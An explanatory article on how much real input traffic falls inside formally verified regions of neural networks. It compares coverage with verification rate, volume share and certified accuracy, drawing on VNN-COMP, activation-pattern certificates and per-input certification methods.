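# How much real input traffic falls inside formally verified regions of a neural network

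## Certificates, regions and what coverage means

Formal verification of neural networks tries to prove mathematically that a network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. Researchers apply it to networks whose errors could hurt somebody, such as those that advise pilots, steer vehicles or answer medical questions. Ordinary testing checks only the inputs that someone tries, while a proof can cover infinitely many. But the stated set is often tiny, such as all the images that differ imperceptibly from one particular photograph, and a deployed system receives whatever its cameras, sensors or users send. The share of this traffic that falls inside the verified sets has to be measured separately, and it can be close to zero even when the proofs are correct.

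### The question a verifier answers

A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. It takes a network, an input region and an output property. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the network as a function f that turns one list of numbers into another, and the verifier's task as deciding whether f(x) has the property for every x in the region. In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it returns "proved", and the proof is a certificate. If it finds one, it returns "refuted". If it can do neither before time or memory runs out, it returns "unknown". A verified region is a region with a certificate, and V is the union of all the verified regions of a network.

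The two most common shapes of region are the ball and the box. A ball contains all inputs within a fixed distance of a reference input. If distance is measured as the largest change to any one coordinate, the ball is a cube. For example, a ball of radius 2/255 around a photograph contains every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than two of the 255 brightness steps. The property usually verified for a ball is local robustness, which means that the network assigns the same class to every input in it. A box has separate lower and upper limits for each coordinate, which suits sensor readings with different units and ranges. Less common regions include the set of all inputs that switch on the same neurons.

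Most of the leading verifiers rely on bound propagation, which starts with an interval for each input and computes the resulting intervals layer by layer. For a layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, the lower limit of the output is W⁺l + W⁻u + b, where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Swapping l and u gives the upper limit. The final intervals contain every value the network's outputs can take on the region. If the interval for "stop sign" lies wholly above the intervals for all other classes, this proves that the network classifies every input in the region as a stop sign.

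Interval propagation can produce slack, meaning bounds wider than the true output range. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results. The output is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. Interval propagation bounds the sum and the difference each between −2 and 2, treats them as independent, and gives an output range of −4 to 4. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 3, even though it does. A tighter method, CROWN, expresses the bounds as linear functions of the original inputs, which preserves the dependence and gives exactly −2 to 2 here. CROWN's bounds also have slack in larger networks, because it has to replace each bend in the network's function with straight lines above and below it.

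Both methods are sound, meaning they never return "proved" for a false property, but incomplete, meaning they may return "unknown" for a true one. A complete verifier adds branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts, computes bounds for each part and repeats until every part is resolved. Given unlimited time, it always reaches a definite result, but the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes the splitting in a verifier called VERAPAK. It might divide each side of a 10-by-8 rectangle into four and check the 16 pieces separately. A piece that straddles the border between two classes can remain "unknown" however finely the program cuts it, so a naive program would never stop.

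So V depends on the verifier as well as the network, and a better verifier can enlarge V for the same network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls inputs "false negatives" if the network is robust around them but an incomplete verifier finds no proof. Nobody can count these directly, but an attack that searches for counterexamples gives an upper bound on the share of robust inputs. If the attack succeeds on a fifth of the inputs, at most four fifths can be robust.

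V excludes regions that have only been checked statistically, because a certificate must rule out every violation. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) accept a box once enough random points in it all have the desired property. By their formula, 459 successes in a row give 99% confidence that at least 99% of the box's volume has the property. The remaining 1% may contain violations.

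### Coverage and three figures that resemble it

Let X be an input drawn at random from the operational distribution, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use (reliability engineers call a description of it an operational profile). Coverage is the probability that this input lies in a verified region:

c = P(X ∈ V)

The definition has a precedent in selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the probability mass of the region where the classifier answers. The two definitions are the same except that "has a certificate" replaces "answers".

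"Coverage" has other meanings elsewhere. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, notes that software testers measure it in lines of code executed, and that an early adaptation to neural networks counted the neurons whose activation passed a threshold. Within verification, Marzari and colleagues use the word for a ratio of volumes, as does *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), which reports 95% coverage on a toy control problem. Readers therefore need to check what a coverage percentage is a share of.

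Three other figures are easy to mistake for c. The verification rate is the share of attempted regions that the verifier proves. The volume share is the fraction of the input space's volume that V occupies. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the ball around them.

All four differ in this invented example. A network switches a heater on or off based on a single temperature reading between 0 and 50 degrees, and its decision changes at 21. The property to verify is that the decision stays the same throughout a region. Engineers try four boxes: 0 to 20, 20 to 22, 22 to 35, and 35 to 50. The verifier proves the property for three of them and refutes it for the box from 20 to 22, which contains the switching point. In winter, 60% of readings fall between 20 and 22 because the heater keeps the room there,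 and the other 40% lie below 19 or above 23. The engineers also label 100 readings in the same proportions and submit a ball around each, extending one degree either side. Verification fails for the 60 balls near the switching point and succeeds for the other 40, but the network's decision is wrong according to the label on 10 of those 40 readings.

| Figure | Calculation | Needs labels? | Heater |
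|---|---|---|---|
| Verification rate | proved regions ÷ attempted regions | no | 75% |
| Volume share | size of V ÷ size of the input space | no | 96% |
| Certified accuracy | correct test inputs with a certified ball ÷ all test inputs | yes | 30% |
| Coverage | probability that an input in use lies in V | no | 40% |

The verification rate is the easiest of these to inflate. If the engineers split the 35-to-50 box into a hundred slices, the verifier proves 102 regions out of 103, a rate of 99%, but V still contains the same inputs. Coverage also depends on which inputs arrive, so with the same network and the same proofs, it is 100% on a summer day when the room never drops below 23 degrees.

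### Why volume misleads

The volume share looks like a plausible stand-in for coverage in one dimension, but not in higher dimensions. In a space of 30 coordinates, each running from 0 to 1, a box that spans 0.9 of the range in every coordinate has a volume of 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042, so it holds about 4% of the space. For a small picture of a handwritten digit, which has 784 pixels, a box with the same span in every coordinate holds roughly 10⁻³⁶ of the space.

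The 30-dimensional box's share of the inputs can be very different from its share of the volume. If the box runs from 0.05 to 0.95 in each coordinate, it contains every input when real coordinates all stay between 0.3 and 0.7, but none when one sensor always reads its maximum of 1. Its 4% of the volume means 4% of the inputs only if the inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, which is rare in real data. *NLP Verification* (2024) reports measurements for sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences. One set of boxes had a volume 19 orders of magnitude larger than another but was only 3% better at containing new sentences.

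Papers nonetheless readily describe a share of volume as a share of inputs. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for computing the "proportion" of inputs that satisfy a property, but formally defines it as a ratio of volumes. In its running example, a network assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots, and the property requires the network to get at least 90% of the first lot's area right. That requirement is sensible, but if the other 10% were the strip beside the entrance, most cars would pass through it. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which uses random sampling to check the software that compiles networks, is more careful and warns that its uniform perturbations "define a test distribution, not deployment traffic".

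Using volume as the measure also requires a definition of the whole input space. Papernot points out that the set of valid inputs is often poorly defined. It is easy to state a range of pixel values, but saying which of the resulting images are natural is much of what the network was supposed to learn. Coverage avoids this problem because a sample of actual inputs is enough to estimate it.

### Fixed regions and regions around each arriving input

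Engineers can build V in two ways. The first is to compute a list of regions before deployment and store it. Checking whether an input lies in a stored box takes two comparisons per coordinate, or 60 for a box in 30 dimensions, so a monitor can do it while the system runs. The second is to try to certify a ball around each input as it arrives. If the verifier succeeds, the input lies in V because it is the centre of the ball. This approach requires a verifier run for every input.

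The size of the region matters much more when the list is fixed, because a ball around a stored example helps only if later inputs land in it. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022) describes networks that could be verified on balls of radius 0.001 around embedded sentences. The closest sentences in the data set were about 0.05 apart, so each ball was unlikely to contain any valid sentence except the one at its centre. With certification on arrival, a ball of that size would still count, because it would surround the sentence somebody had just typed.

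Neither approach needs a human label, because each checks only whether the input is within the limits of a stored region or whether the network's own decision stays constant around it. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) makes the corresponding point for classifiers that abstain, whose coverage depends only on the rule for abstaining, whereas measuring their error rate requires labels. An operator can take N logged inputs, count the K that lie in V and use K/N as an estimate of c. Since logs are easier to obtain than labels, coverage is one of the easier properties of a deployed network to measure. However, it doesn't measure correctness beyond the certified property. An input can be in the middle of a certified ball throughout which the network gives the same wrong answer.

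### What researchers prove things about

The broadest view of current practice comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, whose organisers run competing verifiers on a common set of problems each year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest round. The unit is an instance, which combines a network, a property with its input region, and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of them and refuted 1,182, a verification rate of 59%. Six of the benchmarks show how varied the regions are:

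| Region | Benchmark | Instances | Proved by winner | Refuted by winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls around test photographs | CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Balls around pictures of road signs | Traffic Signs Recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small movements of a camera indoors | MetaRoom | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Boxes of aircraft sensor values | ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Boxes around reworded sentences | safeNLP | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
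| Every state within set limits | cersyve | 12 | 6 | 6 |

MetaRoom has the best rate in the table and some of the smallest regions. Its own examples are a camera shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera leaves such a region almost at once. At the other extreme, cersyve uses the network in a safety argument for a controlled machine, and the property has to hold in every state within stated limits. A proof therefore gives 100% coverage as long as the machine stays within those limits. These machines have two to six state variables.

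The 59% also depends on how the instances were chosen. To make the contest harder, the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify, and it includes some with known counterexamples. Another benchmark consists of logic puzzles encoded as networks, half of them provable by construction. The organisers also recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, though only one for the winner.

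None of the benchmark descriptions in the competition report gives the share of real inputs that fall in the regions, though a few benchmarks, including one on malware, have no description yet. The closest measure is a table of certified accuracy for six image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One classifier, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, classifies 83.54% of the images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% for balls of radius 2/255. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.58%.

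Coverage depends on how a system would use the certificates. If it certified a ball around each arriving photograph, with the same time limit, and its photographs resembled the test images, coverage would be at least 66.04%. It could reach 82.50%, because the 16.46% of images that the network gets wrong may have certified balls too. If the system instead stored the certified balls around the test images and checked new photographs against them, a photograph would be covered only if all 3,072 of its colour values were within two brightness steps of those in one test image. Each ball fills about 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³ of the space of possible images, and coverage would be practically zero unless the traffic repeated the test set.

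## Handwritten digits: regions around training images and regions defined by neuron activity

Certified balls around stored photographs cover almost no new photographs because each ball is so small. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) proposes a larger kind of region and tests it on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The paper builds regions from the training images and measures how many of the 10,000 separate test images fall inside. Its headline figures are 0% for balls around the training images and up to 84% for regions defined by which neurons an input activates. The 0% figure is well supported, but the 84% is for one digit only, and the regions that the paper verifies over the whole input space contain about 10% of the test set.

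### Why balls around training images miss new images

MNIST pixels range in brightness from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is again the largest difference in any one pixel. Geng and colleagues computed this distance for all pairs of images of the same digit. For every digit, even the closest pair was much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 round of VNN-COMP. So a ball of that radius around any image contains no other image of the same digit in the collection.

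A small shift in a pen stroke can make this distance large. If two people write nearly the same 1, but one stroke lies a pixel further to the right, some pixel along its edge is ink in one image and background in the other. The distance is then close to 1 even if the other 783 pixels agree.

An example from the paper shows why larger balls don't solve this. The training image closest to one test image of a 1 is 0.5294 away, which means that some pixel differs by 135 of the 255 brightness steps. A ball around the training image would need at least that radius to include the test image. But an adversarial example, an image altered to make the network err, is only 0.2 away from the training image, and the network classifies it as an 8. No verifier could therefore prove that a ball of radius 0.2 or more around the training image is robust, because the ball would contain this counterexample.

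A more robust network would not close this gap either, because no network can have certified balls of radius 0.5294 around images of two different digits, such as a 1 and an 8. A uniform grey image, with every pixel at brightness 0.5, is at most 0.5 away from every possible image. It would therefore lie inside both balls, and a network cannot assign it to both classes.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by some of the same researchers. It reports that balls of radius 0.2, the largest in the 2024 competition, would contain no MNIST test images.

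### Activation patterns as regions

The alternative is to define regions by the activity of neurons inside the network. The networks in these experiments use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is active if its output is positive and inactive otherwise. Two images of a 1 can differ greatly in their pixels and still activate mostly the same neurons.

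A neural activation pattern is a pair of sets (A, D). An input follows the pattern if it activates every neuron in A and no neuron in D, while the remaining neurons may be in either state. To find a pattern for one digit, Geng and colleagues run all its training images through the network and record p, the share of images that activate each neuron. They then choose a relaxing factor δ between 0.5 and 1 and sort the neurons:

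A = neurons with p ≥ δ, D = neurons with p ≤ 1 − δ

A toy network in the paper has six neurons and separates green points from red ones. Eight of the ten green points produce the states + − − + − +, and the other two produce + + − + − +. Only the second neuron varies, so at δ = 1 the green pattern is + \* − + − +, where the star means either state is allowed.

The relaxing factor applies to each neuron separately, so far fewer than 99% of the training images may follow a pattern mined at 0.99. In the 2025 paper by Geng and colleagues, the 0.99 pattern for the digit 1 fixes 745 neurons in a network with four layers of 256 neurons each. If each of the 745 independently excluded 1% of the images, fewer than one image in a thousand would follow the whole pattern. However, 75% of the training images of a 1 follow it, because the exceptions are rarer than 1% per neuron or fall on the same images.

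A pattern of neuron activity defines a region of the input space without setting limits for each pixel. Fixing the state of every neuron gives a single flat-sided cell in which the network's output is a linear function of the input. Leaving some neurons free joins many such cells, often into an irregular shape. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes these as "input regions beyond local perturbation balls".

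Geng and colleagues checked the regions with Marabou, a verifier that turns the network into a system of equations and inequalities and searches for a solution. For a ReLU neuron with input u and output v, there are normally two cases to consider. A pattern fixes the case for each neuron it lists, with v = u and u ≥ 0 for neurons in A, and v = 0 and u ≤ 0 for neurons in D. The researchers then add the negation of what they want to prove, for instance that the score for 8 is at least as high as the score for 1. If the system has no solution, no input that follows the pattern can be classified as an 8. Nine such queries, one for each wrong digit, certify the pattern if none has a solution.

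A monitor can check whether a new image follows a stored pattern without running a verifier. The network already computes the neurons' states, so the monitor only has to compare them with the list.

### What the 84% refers to

At a relaxing factor of 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. In the test set, 959 of the 1,135 images of a 1 (84%) follow this pattern, and no images of other digits do. As far as Geng and colleagues knew, nobody had formally verified a significant fraction of unseen test images before.

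The 84% is a probability given that the image shows a 1. Coverage of all the traffic is an average over the digits, weighted by how often each one arrives:

c = Σ P(digit d) × P(X ∈ V | digit d)

1s make up 11.35% of the test set, so a certificate for the digit 1 alone covers 0.1135 × 0.845, or 9.6%, of the test set. Coverage depends on the mix of digits, and would be about 25% if three in ten incoming digits were 1s.

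The paper also counts the test images that follow each of the other patterns. Added up over the ten digits, the counts are:

| Relaxing factor | Images in their own digit's pattern | Images in another digit's pattern | Images of a 1 in the pattern for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 | 1,124 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 | 959 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 | 456 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 | 126 |

At 0.99, coverage would be 78% if all ten patterns had certificates, but Geng and colleagues report a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1. For all ten, they proved the weaker result that no input can follow two patterns at once. Ten certificates would require this, since an input that followed two patterns would need two different classes. But the result doesn't guarantee the certificates, because the network may still classify an input that follows only the pattern for 9 as a 4.

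The researchers found such an input in another experiment. They took seven competition images with known adversarial examples nearby and tried to prove robustness only for the part of each ball that also follows the digit's pattern. Within 0.3 of one image of a 9, Marabou found an input that follows the 0.99 pattern for 9 but that the network classifies as a 4. This input also lies in the larger region defined by the pattern alone, so the pattern cannot be certified. The researchers tested this image on the smaller of their two MNIST networks, but they do not say which network produced the counts in the table. If it was the same one, the other nine patterns could cover at most 7,007 test images, or 70%.

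Raising the relaxing factor enlarges the regions but makes it less likely that anything can be proved about them. At 1.00, a neuron enters a pattern only if every training image of the digit agrees on its state. The resulting patterns contain 97% of the test images, but the guarantee fails. For the digit 1, Marabou found inputs that follow the pattern but that the network classifies as 0, 2, 8 or 9. For any pair of digits, the researchers could also construct an input that follows both patterns. At least one pattern in every pair is therefore unprovable, so at most one of the ten patterns could have a certificate.

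Lowering the factor adds neurons to the patterns and shrinks the regions. The digit 1 patterns at 0.95 and 0.90 are certified automatically, because every input that follows either one also follows the proved pattern at 0.99, but they contain only 40% and 11% of the test images of a 1, respectively. Mistakes also become rarer. At 0.99, 24 of the 7,839 images inside the patterns (0.3%) have a different label. An operator could get this low error rate without any proof by accepting only images that follow a pattern, as in ordinary selective classification.

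### Colour photographs

The results on the CIFAR-10 photographs are weaker and give no coverage figure. Geng and colleagues used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons and found no usable pattern at 1.00. They did not report a proof of any pattern over the whole input space. Instead they took seven competition images with known adversarial examples nearby, and tried to prove the part of each ball that follows the pattern. They also ruled out only one wrong class per image, the next one in the list. The table shows how many of the seven they proved:

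| Radius | Factor 0.99 | Factor 0.95 | Factor 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The paper bases its claim to have made the verifiable bound ten times larger on the last row. It adds that a ball with ten times the radius has 10³⁰⁷² times the volume. This is true of the whole ball, but the proof covers only the part inside the pattern. The paper does not report how large that part is or how many test photographs follow the patterns. On MNIST, the 0.90 patterns contained only 8% of the test images.

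### Meaningless images and shared mistakes

These regions may contain much more than digits, because the neuron states that define them don't require an image to look like handwriting. Many of the inputs that follow the pattern for 1 may look like noise to a person, but the certificate guarantees that the network classifies them all as 1.

Geng and colleagues accept that their search areas contain "both garbage and good images" and say this is why they look at the activation pattern first. If the verifier finds no counterexample, they treat this as strong evidence of robustness, though only within the pattern. If it finds a counterexample that looks like a real digit, they have found a real weakness. If the counterexample is garbage, they can use it to refine the pattern.

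This is a reasonable answer to the concern that meaningless images will spoil the proofs. Such images are mostly harmless for coverage, because they add nothing to c unless the network receives them. That may well happen if a scanner breaks, and a monitor would then report some of the noise as covered.

The regions may also reproduce the network's mistakes, since they are defined by its activity. If the network mistakes a sloppy 7 for a 1, the image probably activates many of the same neurons as a 1 and may fall inside the region for 1. The paper shows a test image like this, labeled 7, and its appendix displays 28 test images that follow the pattern of a digit other than their label. The researchers argue that these labels are wrong and that a person would agree with the network. That may be true of the 28, but they were selected from up to 208 such images at a factor of 1.00. At 0.99, where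 the digit 1 pattern is certified, its region contains no test image of any other digit. With 959 images and no errors, the true error rate in this region is probably below about 0.3%.

A certificate can cover many inputs and still add little to the network's answer. If a region is defined as all inputs for which the score for 1 is the highest, the network classifies every input in it as a 1 by definition, so the proof is trivial. Ten such regions, one for each digit, would cover practically all traffic but add no information. Membership in a region defined by a pattern of hidden neurons does add information, but it adds less as the region grows to include more of the inputs that the network classifies as a 1.

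A certified ball provides a margin, which a pattern does not. An image can follow a pattern and still lie at the edge of its region, where changing the brightness by one step switches a neuron and moves the image outside. The certificate does not rule out a different answer outside the region. Coverage by patterns and coverage by balls therefore come with different guarantees, and higher coverage does not make patterns the better choice.

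### Looser patterns with the same guarantee

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* starts from the observation that a pattern with 745 fixed neurons probably contains many that the proof does not need. Freeing a neuron can only enlarge the region. The paper's most thorough method, Coarsen, first checks that the verifier can prove the original pattern. It then frees each neuron in turn, running the verifier once per neuron. If the proof still succeeds within five minutes, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, Coarsen restores its fixed state.

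The researchers applied it to MNIST and to a small network that classifies breast tumours from measurements, with two possible labels:

| Class | Neurons fixed, before → after | Share of the class's test inputs inside, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.51% → 98.78% |
| Digit 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.11% → 98.59% |
| Digit 4 | 712 → 506 | 75.24% → 97.45% |
| Tumour, label 0 | 102 → 31 | 81.40% → 95.35% |
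| Tumour, label 1 | 93 → 32 | 80.28% → 94.37% |

Two faster methods produced smaller gains. Freeing random groups of neurons took 25 to 33 verifier runs per digit and reached about 93%. Using adversarial examples to guess which neurons matter took 15 to 21 runs and reached 81% to 86%.

The test set has 3,097 images of these three digits, and about 3,040 of them fall inside the enlarged regions. The three certificates would therefore cover about 30% of all 10,000 test images. The tumour network is the only case here with certificates for every class, and its coverage must lie between the two figures in the table, at around 95%. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this network's accuracy as 95.61% in a longer preprint of the same paper. The share of inputs inside the proved region of their own class cannot exceed that figure, because the network classifies all of those inputs correctly. The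 two regions thus contain nearly every test case that the network gets right, so a doctor learns little more from membership than from the network's answer.

The paper also fits a box around a central training image to estimate how much the regions grew in volume. For the three digits, the estimated volume grew by a factor of between a million and a billion, while the share of test images inside the regions grew by less than half.

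The MNIST figures warrant caution. In the appendix, which covers the remaining digits, Coarsen's rows for 2, 3 and 5 exactly repeat those for 0, 1 and 4, and the rows for 7, 8 and 9 repeat them again, which looks like a copying error. The row for 9 also implies that the verifier proved the original pattern for 9, but Geng and colleagues had found a counterexample to that pattern in 2023, apparently on the same network. The starting share for the digit 1 is 70%, compared with 84% in the earlier paper at the same relaxing factor, and the later paper does not explain the difference. The 2024 preprint by Geng and colleagues also accepts a pattern as verified if the proof holds only within a ball, whereas the 2025 version requires a proof for the pattern's whole region. The percentages measure coverage only under the 2025 definition.

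The largest network in the 2025 paper is VGG-19, which classifies ImageNet photographs. The researchers could not verify patterns for the 8,192 neurons they studied in it, so they estimated the patterns without a verifier. These patterns contained between 23% and 87% of a class's test images, depending on the class and the method. They also excluded every adversarial example that two standard attacks produced, which suggests they could be used to detect adversarial inputs. However, the regions do not count towards V because they have no certificates.

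## Image classifiers that certify each input as it arrives

A system can certify a ball around each image as it arrives, instead of relying on stored balls or activation patterns, which have to be computed in advance. If the image passes this check, the system uses the network's answer; otherwise it abstains and hands the image to a fallback, such as a person. Coverage is then the share of incoming images that pass.

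The check has to be fast, because the 1,000 seconds per photograph that VNN-COMP allowed would be far too long for a moving car. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes two main strands of research on certified classifiers, Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing, and both suit this design. Both usually measure changes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, so the ball is round instead of a cube. A common radius for CIFAR-10 photographs is 36/255, or 0.141, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. It allows one colour value to change by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values to change by about two thirds of a step each.

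### Comparing score gaps with a Lipschitz bound

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input moves. If "cat" scores 2.4 higher than "dog" for some image, and that gap can shrink by at most 3 per unit of distance, then "dog" cannot overtake "cat" within 0.8 of that image.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, explain how to obtain such a bound for a network whose layers multiply their input by a matrix M and then apply ReLU. The operator norm of a matrix, written ‖M‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so the layers before the last can stretch a distance by at most the product of their operator norms. The last layer has one row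 of weights per class, and the length of the difference between two rows limits how fast the gap between those two scores can change. For classes i and j in a network of n layers, the bound is:

L(i, j) = ‖M₁‖ × … × ‖Mₙ₋₁‖ × ‖row j − row i‖

An image whose top class is j passes at radius r if score(j) − score(i) > r × L(i, j) for every other class i.

In an invented example, a network has two layers before the last. They stretch distances by at most factors of 2 and 1.5, so together they stretch them by at most a factor of 3. In the last layer, the row of weights for "cat" is at distance 1 from the row for "dog" and distance 2 from the row for "truck". An image scores 9.0 for "cat", 6.6 for "dog" and 4.8 for "truck".

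| Rival class | Gap to "cat" | Bound L | Gap needed at radius 0.5 | Gap needed at radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Truck | 4.2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The image passes at radius 0.5 and fails at 0.75. It fails because of "truck", although "dog" is the runner-up, since the gap to "truck" can close twice as fast. The method can certify this image only at radii below 4.2/6, or 0.7.

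The system computes the bounds once, before deployment. On a laptop, this took Tobler and colleagues 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but checking each image then took about 8 milliseconds. The method's weakness is that its bounds can be loose, because multiplying the layers' norms ignores that one layer may shrink the direction the previous layer stretched most. Hu and colleagues tighten the bounds by building their network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

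### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's answers. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common class. If one class wins by a wide margin, a small change to the image cannot change the result, because two nearly identical images produce nearly the same distribution of noisy copies.

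*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a procedure for this called CERTIFY, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives typical settings for CIFAR-10. The system first uses 100 noisy copies to choose a candidate class. It then counts how often the network picks that class on 10,000 fresh copies. From this count it computes p_lower, a value chosen so that the true probability of the class is at least that high with 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is:

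R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_lower)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, a p_lower of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58. If p_lower is below 0.5, the system abstains.

Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives a p_lower of only 0.9993 and a radius of 0.80. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) shows this trade-off on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, its method, FT-CADIS, certifies 71.9% of images correctly at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certifies 60.7% at radius 0.5 and 54.0% at radius 1.

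The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to a single run of the network, so the operator has to run the network thousands of times per image. Because the vote is estimated by sampling, each image also has up to a 0.1% chance that its computed radius is too large. Strictly, images certified this way fall outside V, which includes only inputs with a proof, so pass rates for smoothing measure coverage by a slightly weaker guarantee.

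### Certified rates on clean test images

Published results usually give certified accuracy. The table compares four recent methods. LipNeXt is the Lipschitz network by Hu and colleagues, and FT-CADIS uses smoothing. HyCAS, from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), builds randomness into the network's attention layers. GenEllips, from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), relies on how a pretrained network groups images internally.

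| Data set | Euclidean radius | Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | LipNeXt | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | GenEllips | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | GenEllips | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | HyCAS | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | LipNeXt | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.141 | LipNeXt | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.141 | LipNeXt | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | LipNeXt | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | FT-CADIS | 60.1% |

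A coverage figure for this design means little without its radius, because engineers can raise coverage by choosing a smaller radius. Radii are also hard to compare across data sets. ImageNet photographs usually enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels, and at that size a radius of 1 lets all the colour values change together by only about two thirds of a step each.

As with the VNN-COMP classifier, coverage lies between certified accuracy and certified accuracy plus the error rate. LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its coverage there is between 81.7% and 89.0%. On ImageNet at the same radius, it classifies only 57.0% of images correctly, so its coverage is between 41.2% and 84.2%. An operator could measure coverage exactly by counting the inputs that pass certification.

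The true share of robust images lies between the share that a verifier certifies and the share on which attacks fail. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification*, a relatively tight verifier certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes. Running a faster verifier first raised this to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes, because the faster one certified some images on which the tight one had failed to reach a solution. Attacks failed on 48% of the images, so better verification could add at most 12 percentage points for that network.

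For some networks trained with certification in mind, certified accuracy is almost as high as accuracy under attack, which is the most any verifier could certify. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 35.3% for cubes of radius 8/255 and an accuracy under attack of 35.7%. A better verifier could raise that certified accuracy by at most about 0.4 percentage points, so a larger gain would require a different network.

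### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can have very different coverage. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. They trained each network until it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to try to certify cubes around the first 100 test images. They repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect frost in images of the Martian surface, with a target accuracy of 84%.

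| Data set | Radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified shares differed by as much as 83 points. This is probably partly because the researchers measured in the range of radii where the certified share falls fastest. The mean share drops from 82% to 22% as the radius grows by a third, so a slight difference in typical margins between two networks produces a large difference in coverage.

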